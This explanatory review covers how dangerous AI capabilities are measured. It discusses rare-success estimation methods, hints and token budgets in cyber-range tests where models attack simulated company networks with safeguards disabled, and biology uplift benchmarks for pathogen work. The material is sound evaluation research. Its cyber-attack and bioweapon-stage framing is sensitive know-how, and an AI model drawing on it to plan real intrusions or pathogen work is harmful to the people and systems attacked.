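Sometimes an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In a DeepMind task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at each. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in a single attempt.

However, an agent in the real world may get many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the success rate is the same at all four milestones, a rate above 8.8% would give 40 failures in a row less than a 2.5% chance. At 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600.

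The answer then depends on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row and can make at least 169 attempts before reaching the 1% limit. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the limit is 10 attempts. The same forty failures are therefore much less reassuring if the agent can save its work and try again.

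Both figures assume that the agent does no better from a state it reached itself than from the prepared one. The paper calls this the transport assumption and notes that the milestone test doesn't check it. The figures also assume that the agent can't complete a task without reaching the milestones, which was often false in the ten-task test.

### Why expert best-of-N comes out so low

Expert best-of-N works on tasks that have no natural milestones, and it can bring out behaviour that a model would rarely show unaided. The expert's help makes the agent more successful than it would be alone, so the formula has to scale the result down, but it scales it down far too much.

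The formula treats the expert's choice as information. It assigns the $i$-th message on the list a prior probability of $1/(i(i+1))$, and these probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. Choosing message $i$ then counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits, and a total of $b$ bits corresponds to a success rate of $2^{-b}$. Even the first message counts as one bit, so every step at least halves the estimate. On a task with ten trivial steps, the estimate can't exceed 1 in 1,024, even if the agent never fails.

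This happened almost exactly in the doubling task, where the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight choices of the first message produce (1/256).

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling. In importance sampling, a researcher draws from a distribution in which the event of interest is common, then multiplies each result by a weight, $p/q$, where $p$ is the result's true probability and $q$ is its probability in the distribution used. At a step where nearly any message would help, the expert's choice changes almost nothing, so the weight should be close to 1, but the method's formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

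The researchers tried the method on all ten tasks, with three runs each and 16 messages at every step. The estimates ranged from nearly zero to 13.8%, and every one was below the true rate. The estimates also ranked the tasks incorrectly. The hardest task, modifying a script, got 0.8%, while the freon task, which the agent solved 91% of the time, got 0.2%. The researchers left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, since a failure would mean infinitely many bits. Including those runs as zeros would have lowered the estimates further.

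No table could reliably convert bits into success rates. Suppose an easy task needs few bits and a hard task needs many. Each trivial step added to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the two tasks need about the same number of bits but have very different success rates.

On very hard steps, the formula could instead overestimate the success rate. With 16 messages to choose from, the smallest possible factor is 1/(16 × 17), or 1 in 272. If only one message in 10,000 would make progress and the expert happens to see it, the estimate for that step is far too high. This did not happen on the ten tasks, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities are especially likely to encounter such steps.

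### Why a golden solution gives only a lower bound

An agent's success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the transcripts that end in success. The golden solution is one of them, and none of the others can have a negative probability, so the total must be at least as large. (This holds if the sampling settings match and the agent's tools respond as they did for the human.)

The bound ignores every other solution, as in the example of the 1,000 working programs, so it is usually far too low to be useful. For 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the bound is about 10<sup>−23</sup>. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs an upper limit on the success rate, which this method can't provide. For these reasons, Højmark and his co-authors didn't test it.

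### Other ways to estimate rare success

The same researchers proposed replacing expert best-of-N with the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert estimates the success rate as the fraction of sampled messages that would make progress, then continues from the best one. The overall estimate is the product of these rates. Because a trivial step now gets a rate near 1, the estimates were much closer to the true rates. They were 98% for the doubling task (true rate 96%) and 70% for the food sales task (true rate 95%). On the freon task, however, the estimate was 24% and the true rate was 91%.

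This method assumes that a message that makes no progress can never lead to success, so it understates the success rate of agents that recover from mistakes. It also assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed after any of the helpful messages. Success is probably more likely after the best one, which pushes the estimate up. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no guarantee that they will. For important decisions, the method's inventors trusted only end-to-end runs.

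Højmark and colleagues suggested looking at the methods physicists and chemists use to simulate rare events, particularly weighted ensembles. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted this method. A program generates many responses at once, pauses them at intervals, makes extra copies of those that seem closer to the event, and drops some of the others. Each response carries a weight, and copies split the weight of the group they came from, so the final estimate is unbiased however the program chooses which responses to copy. Unlike a golden start, this method never puts the model in a state it didn't reach itself.

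An unbiased estimate can still be useless. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of the method needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling. With a poor measure of progress, it needed more than twice as many as ordinary sampling, and when the program grouped responses at random, the estimate was zero in 91% of experiments. All the tests used single responses. Copying an agent partway through a task is harder, because the evaluator has to copy the agent's transcript and any files and programs it has changed.

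Gains can be much larger for rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report an average improvement of more than 800 times for events with a probability below one in ten million in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They show this only in small models generating text, and they warn that importance weights can become unstable over long runs.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, as the milestone method does, and test this approach on very small models. Their approach often beat the best earlier method when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

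A different approach extrapolates from unaided attempts alone to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. An evaluator can calculate this for a single problem from the success rate per attempt, as for a memorized passage, but can't do the same for a whole benchmark using its average rate. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 0.1%. Within 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first but has less than a 10% chance of solving the second, so the average pass@100 is about 55%. Calculating pass@100 from the average success rate of about 5% would instead give nearly 100%.

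In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimated how difficulty varies across problems and devoted most attempts to the problems that the model had solved least often. They checked their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts per problem against records of 10,000 attempts on each, and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. One earlier method consistently underestimated success when the number of attempts, $k$, was large, and another sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the far larger number that a deployed model receives.

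Extrapolation avoids any bias from golden starts or prescribed milestones, but it needs some successes to work from. Kazdan and his co-authors could not check their predictions for problems that a model solves less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also assume that attempts are independent, so their method does not cover an agent that learns from earlier failures.

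## How much do hints and subtasks change the results of cyber evaluations?

The effect of help on a cyber evaluation result depends on what the model can already do alone. In April 2025, two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network when they had part of the attack code, but not when they had only the goal or a rough plan. Older models failed even with the code. By December 2026, the best models were breaking into much harder networks without hints. For current models, the effect of hints therefore matters less than how scores on isolated tasks compare with success in a whole attack.

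### A rough plan or part of the code

OpenAI introduced its first cyber range, a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks, in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025. The range had two scenarios. Online Retailer imitates the network of a small web shop, and the model has to obtain sensitive data from the shop's cloud storage. The other scenario has only two machines, and OpenAI designed it to be easier. In both, the model starts with access to one machine inside the network and has to find the weaknesses for itself. OpenAI ran each scenario in three settings:

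- Goal only: the model gets the objective and a key for logging in to the first machine.
- Hints: the model also gets a rough plan, which identifies the relevant parts of the network and roughly the order in which to deal with them.
- Solver code: the model gets part of a program that solves the scenario.

These are the models that solved each scenario, out of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini:

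| Scenario | Goal only | Hints | Solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Retailer | none | none | o3, o4-mini |
| Two machines | none | none | o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini |

OpenAI scored the two settings without code by pass@12, which requires only one success in 12 attempts, and the setting with code by the success rate of a single attempt. The models passed only when given the code, even though that setting had the stricter measure.

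Still, OpenAI ran only 30 trials per setting for Online Retailer and 16 for the smaller scenario. A model that succeeds in 9.5% of runs has about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row and a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why all five models failed in both settings, but some of their true success rates may have been above zero.

Milestones show where the help took effect. With only the goal, no model got far in Online Retailer. With the rough plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further before getting stuck at one difficult step, and with the code they got past it. Counting only complete successes would have shown no benefit from the plan.

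But an incomplete list of milestones can make a model look closer to success than it is. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone without help and still failed, because it couldn't carry out the last part of the attack properly. OpenAI had left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically, and cautioned that its milestones were only a rough measure of progress. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found that estimates from milestones tend to be too low.

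A model also has to be able to use the help. The older models did not always read the solver code properly and had trouble running complex commands, so the help made no difference to the weakest models in Online Retailer. It made a large difference to o3 and o4-mini. It would make little difference to the success rate of a model that can solve the scenario alone.

### Online Retailer seven months later

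OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, passed Online Retailer, which GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 had all failed. The card no longer mentions hints or solver code, so the pass was presumably unaided.

By then OpenAI had replaced pass@12 with a single pass or fail for each scenario after 16 trials. It published no success rates, so a pass could mean that the model succeeded in nearly every trial or in very few. OpenAI had also changed the test conditions, letting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continue a task across up to ten context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI credits much of the improvement in its cyber tests to this ability to keep working on long tasks.

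The test with solver code had therefore overstated what o3 could do alone, but it gave developers useful warning seven months before a model passed without the code. One scenario isn't enough to establish the usual lead time, especially since the scoring and working conditions changed during those months.

In a newer scenario, Leaked Token, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached the goal through an unintended misconfiguration and completed only part of the planned route. OpenAI recorded this as a partial pass. Scoring only the planned steps would have given the model too little credit, since a real attacker doesn't care which route the designer planned. Giving the model a rough plan might have steered it away from the shortcut. But the misconfiguration may also have made the scenario easier than intended, which would make the pass weak evidence that the model has the skills the scenario was built to test.

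### Guidance that did not always help

Subtasks give a model less than solver code does. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants attack practice systems to recover a hidden string called a flag. They broke each task into a series of questions that lead up to the flag, which allows three different scores:

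- Unguided performance is the share of tasks an agent solves when it gets only the task.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share of tasks it solves when it also gets the questions, one after another.
- Subtask performance is the average share of the questions that it answers correctly.

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now history.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
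|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance raised the share of solved tasks for four models, lowered it for three, and made no difference for o1-preview. Each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, going from three tasks to six. Where guidance really did lower performance, one possible reason is that the questions commit an agent to one solution when it would have done better with another.

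Subtask scores are much higher than the other two, and o1-preview's is almost five times its unguided score. Like teacher-forced accuracy, the subtask score gives credit for the parts a model gets right in tasks it doesn't finish. On subtasks, o1-preview scored highest, but without guidance it solved fewer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

In some cyber tests, the only hint is a description of the flaw to exploit. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, has one version that describes the flaw to the model and another that gives only a general description of the task. OpenAI used the version without the flaw description for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By contrast, ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack from it, so the result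 doesn't cover finding the flaw. That is fair for flaws that are already public, because a real attacker could look them up, but for undiscovered flaws it leaves out what may be the hardest part of the attack.

### Steps completed and attacks finished

Evaluators can also measure partial progress on a range without giving any hints. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

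Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the attack, but only 30% of its runs reached the end. If three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. The six-step improvement in the average therefore came mostly from the few runs that got past the difficult points and finished the attack.

Over 32 steps, small differences in reliability can greatly change how often a model finishes. If every step had the same chance of success and any failure ended the run, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its runs, while one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished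 3 of 10. These differences are uncertain because there were so few runs. Two models that each finish about 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

In AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, the attack extends to industrial control equipment. The original Mythos Preview failed there, but AISI points out that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A run that started with the office stage already completed would have tested that ability directly, so ground-truth context could have revealed more than the unaided failure did. The newer checkpoint later completed the whole range in 3 of 10 runs.

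The same problem arises whenever a model stalls. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stopped making progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a record doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long attack. Starting the model just after the difficult step could help distinguish between these explanations.

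### Failure for lack of tokens

A model may also fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. The model's commands, their results and its reasoning all use tokens, and evaluators usually limit the total. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. In its first Mythos Preview evaluation, performance was still rising at that limit. Such a run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so many attackers could afford longer runs.

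AISI has often limited models to only 2.5 million tokens on its narrower tasks, which each test a specific skill, so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Six of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

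*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined this more systematically, using AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

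Across several benchmarks, newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate capability more with each generation and make progress look slower than it is.

Even these runs included a little help, because the models received feedback on whether they had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure how much this feedback helped in the cyber tests, but they did measure its effect on other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they were not. On a software benchmark, the gain from a larger budget was the same with or without feedback. In cyber tasks the feedback may often be realistic, since an attacker who reaches the target data usually knows it.

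How testers use the budget also matters. OpenAI found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max clearly stronger than its earlier models on cyber tests, but Irregular, a security company that tested the same model for OpenAI, found it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less capable. OpenAI's system card explains that Irregular had little time to experiment with the model's way of working across several context windows. The two companies also used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

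Hints save tokens because a model with a plan spends less effort on dead ends. Under a tight token limit, a larger budget may therefore provide part of the same benefit as a hint. None of these evaluations varied hints and budgets together, which would be needed to separate their effects.

### Do isolated tasks understate the risk?

Irregular has argued that tests of isolated tasks "underestimate operational risk". Its draft post *CyScenarioBench* introduces a benchmark of multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The company builds each scenario from scratch and keeps it private so that models can't have seen it in training. Some scenarios include simulated employees and defensive tools that respond to what the model does.

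However, the reason given for the claim supports the opposite conclusion. Irregular observes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. A test that hides these failures overstates a model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

Irregular's later results bear this out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for two OpenAI models of 2026 on three kinds of isolated task and on CyScenarioBench:

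| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on every kind of isolated task than on whole scenarios. Much of this gap could come from having to get several tasks right in a row, rather than from a special weakness in combining them. If a scenario required one task of each kind, multiplying the three success rates would give an expected rate of 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The actual results were lower for Sol and higher for Astra, but the comparison is rough because the suites contain different tasks.

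One of the newer scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range combines the two-machine scenario with another about keeping contact with a remote computer, and makes that contact unstable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed each of the original scenarios but failed the combined one. Combining the tasks may not be the only cause, because the unstable connection added its own difficulty.

AISI's figures for open models fit the same pattern. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

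Irregular's claim is more convincing when applied to changes between models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores on isolated tasks rose by 6, 15 and 1 points, while the success rate on whole scenarios more than doubled. Two of the three isolated tasks had almost no room left for improvement. An evaluator who relied on the isolated tasks would have overestimated Sol's ability to complete an attack and underestimated how much Astra had improved.

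### Networks with no planned route

Until recently, the designers of nearly all these tests planted a weakness for the model to find. This helps the model because it guarantees that a way in exists, probably one that a skilled attacker would think of. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite removes that guarantee by using real, current software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), but neither solved any in the most difficult group. On isolated tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100% and 85%, respectively.

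AISI took the same step with Zero Energy, its hardest range when it published the results on 1 December 2026. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so AISI had no intended path on which to base a rough plan. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models solved it in every completed run without human help, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

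| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

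GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded at 94% of Irregular's isolated network tasks but failed on Zero Energy, which shows that a model can score highly on such tasks and still fail against a better-defended network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot AI's October release with Anthropic's June release. The two models were about equally capable on three new ranges with stronger security, but neither completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, so its users can remove its safeguards.

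For Zero Energy, AISI had the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so the results show what the Astra models can do rather than what the public versions will do when asked. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but less to search.

A setup error also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. In effect, they started with the first stage of the attack already done. The Last Ones and OpenAI's scenarios start inside the network too, but by design. This is a reasonable way to test an attacker who already has access, but one starting from outside would first have to find a way in. According to Thesis9, AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

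## What do biology evaluations supply, and what do they leave untested?

Evaluators can't safely let a model make a pathogen the way they can let one attack a whole simulated network, so biology evaluations consist mostly of written questions. These questions contain material that someone starting from scratch would have to produce, such as a list of possible answers, an expert's protocol or a plan that divides the work into stages. On several of these tests, the best models now outscore nearly all human experts. The usefulness of these scores as evidence that a model could carry out a complete project depends on what the format supplies and how strictly the answers are marked.

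### Choosing from a list

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote the questions to cover the precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information. They left out sensitive and export-controlled material, so a high score is evidence that a model has knowledge close to the dangerous kind.

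Evaluators often score WMDP by likelihood, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes for the 408 chemistry questions. The model reads the question, four options labeled A to D, and the cue "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters. Teacher forcing can't inflate the score, because the answer is a single letter and no part of it has to be supplied. The options do help, since a model that knows 53% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 65%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives roughly that score, 64.6%, for the open model CWM on the chemistry questions.

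Models can beat chance on multiple-choice biology questions without seeing the questions, because the options can give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed three language models only the options from WMDP's biology questions and removed every item that the three could guess, which left 868 of 1,273. If all three models had to guess an item correctly for it to be removed, each of them got at least 32% right, compared with the 25% expected from chance. Some of the remaining items may also be easier than they look, since one or two of the models could have guessed them.

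Likelihood scoring can also understate ability, because the model has to choose a letter at once. A model that needs a page of working to reach the right answer gets no credit. This probably lowers current models' scores less than it lowered those of older models. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes AISI's measurement of how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

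WMDP no longer separates strong models from ordinary ones. OpenAI reports a normal accuracy of 84.8% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 WMDP questions. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, scored 86.4% on the biology part. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but these scores don't show that the models are equally useful to a biologist.

### From one correct option to several

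The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers practical laboratory problems, and some questions include an image. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. In the current format, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), each question ends with four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one. It scores zero on the question if it selects a false statement or misses a true one.

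In this format, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. An earlier version had only one correct option per question, and its human baseline was 40%. Much of the difference could be due to lucky guesses, which the new format makes rarer. If the earlier version had four options, people who knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 40% on average. In the new format, someone who decides at random whether to tick each of five statements gets the whole set right only once in 32 tries.

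The new format also penalizes partial knowledge more. A person who judges each of a question's five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 22% of questions fully right. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, which under the same assumptions requires 89% accuracy per statement. The model's score is two and a half times the experts' average, but the gap per statement is only 15 percentage points. Which comparison matters more depends on the use. A scientist looking for ideas can benefit from four good judgments out of five, but someone who follows all five may fail because of the bad one.

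Both versions still give the model the candidate explanations. In a laboratory, somebody has to think of the right explanation before anyone can judge whether it is true.

Small differences between scores on this test mean little. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these changes as meaningful. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.58.

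Developers also describe their tests incompletely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several reports against STREAM, a list of what such reports should disclose. The report on OpenAI's o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a troubleshooting test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for the virology test. Without the missing details, a reader often can't tell whether two developers gave their models the same help.

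### Finding the error in a protocol

Troubleshooting tests give the model an expert's procedure that would work except for a planted error. The procedure is more valuable than a list of answers, which these tests leave out. The question describes the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure.

The procedures in ProtocolQA, a test from the research organization FutureHouse, are common published ones, and the errors are egregious. OpenAI made 108 of the multiple-choice questions harder and more realistic by rewriting them as open questions. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took the test and had a median score of 42%. OpenAI's November 2025 card also lists a "consensus expert baseline" of 54%, but the company labels the same figure the 80th percentile in its 2026 cards. These are different standards, because a consensus score normally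 comes from pooling the experts' answers, while an 80th percentile is the score of one strong individual.

A model that read the original procedure in training might find the error in a ProtocolQA question just by comparing the two versions. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to prevent this. PhD scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, none available online, and substantially altered any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about subtle or realistic mistakes. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%.

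The next table compares two OpenAI models with the 80th percentile of experts on all three tests. Its last column counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on the score Astra could have reached without refusing.

| Test | Experts, 80th percentile | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, several correct options | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
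| ProtocolQA, open questions | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Relative to experts, both models do worse on published procedures than on unpublished ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied mainly on remembered procedures. On ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, both are close to the median expert, though with 108 questions a score near 42% is uncertain by about nine points either way. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, they beat most experts. The comparison is loose because the two groups of experts were different and small, but it gives no sign that memorization explains the TroubleshootingBench scores.

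To keep the results valid in the November 2025 tests of ProtocolQA with web access, OpenAI blocked certain sites and checked the model's browsing for cheating. But a scientist with a failed experiment can look up anything. If the blocked sites included the original procedures, the model had access to less information than a user would.

OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering dropping it, although no score in the table comes near 100%. This could be because some questions have more than one defensible answer. The person who wrote a question knows which error was planted, but another specialist may suggest a different cause that fits the same failed result. The experts' low scores are consistent with this. If this explanation is right, some useful advice is marked wrong, and the test understates how much the model could help.

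The parts of the task that the format removes are probably more important. Anyone answering the question knows that the experiment failed, how it failed, and that the cause is somewhere in the written procedure. In practice, the cause might be a bad batch of material, a faulty instrument or a handling error, and several things may have gone wrong at once. The format also leaves out the work of obtaining or writing a nearly correct procedure.

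On the other hand, the test allows only one answer, while someone in a laboratory can try several. If each suggestion had an independent 48% chance of being right, a person who could try three would solve the problem 86% of the time. But a person who had to solve three such problems, with one try at each, would succeed at all of them only 11% of the time. The single-question score therefore understates success when people can retry and overstates it when they must solve several problems without retries.

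### Separate questions about each stage

OpenAI's long-form questions cover more of a project, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release, divided into five stages. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The model answers each question, and a second model grades the answer against a detailed rubric. OpenAI checked that the grader agreed with a biosecurity expert. A separate set of 60 multiple-choice questions covers the same five stages and concentrates on tacit knowledge, which people normally learn by doing the work or from colleagues who have done it.

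Both sets divide the work into stages for the model, and a bad answer about one stage doesn't affect the question about the next. This has the same effect as starting an agent from a completed milestone. Suppose a model's advice would be good enough 95% of the time at four stages and 10% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 78%, but if one failure ends the project, the chance of getting through all five is 8%. OpenAI makes this point about protein design in the GPT-5.6 card, saying that "a single low-success-rate step can substantially constrain" the chance that a whole project succeeds.

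Multiplying stage scores would not give a reliable estimate either, because a person can repeat a failed stage or find another way past it. Højmark and colleagues found that fixed milestones left out many successful runs. A rubric score measures the quality of an answer, but nobody has measured how good an answer must be before a reader can act on it.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused to answer any of the long-form questions, and the biology tests that OpenAI ran on its 2026 models no longer include them.

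Anthropic uses long tasks that come closer to a continuous project than separate questions do, because the model has to fit the stages together. In two of them, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio and two other companies, an agent designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 end to end, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The tasks end with a design on paper, so the scores don't measure how often the model would succeed in a laboratory.

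Answers this open are difficult to grade. In another Anthropic test, the model designs DNA, and the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would do nothing biologically. The first error understates the model's ability and the second overstates it, and only laboratory work could show which is more common. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

### Likelihood and biological sequences

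Some AI models work on biological sequences instead of language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from natural proteins which amino acids tend to occur in a given context. Evaluators can score such a model much as they score a text model, by the probabilities it assigns to the amino acids of a real protein it was not trained on.

A good score shows that the model has learned patterns that hold across natural proteins. It doesn't show that the model could write a working protein, because during generation the surrounding amino acids are ones the model chose itself. Likelihood also doesn't measure function directly. A sequence with a high likelihood may not work, since one wrong amino acid can disable a protein. Low likelihood is weak evidence that a design would fail, because evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of possible sequences and a new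 one may work well without resembling them. Similarly, the tiny probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave an unseen novel were weak evidence about the novel's English.

Comparing a model's predictions with laboratory measurements is more informative. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has unpublished data on variants of AAV, a harmless virus that carries genes into cells. In OpenAI's version of the test, the model sees how well 5,000 variants assembled, then ranks about 1,000 others by the same ability. The 5,000 measurements are ground-truth context that required laboratory work to produce. On correlation with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect, a simple baseline built on the protein language model ESM-2 scores 0.288, GPT-6 Astra 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 0.600.

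In a similar test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 worked only from the unmodified sequence and its own knowledge. It was more accurate than a basic use of ESM-2 at predicting which variants would assemble. Anthropic calls this kind of test "necessary but insufficient" as a sign that a model could design new sequences, because assembly is among the simplest properties of a virus to predict.

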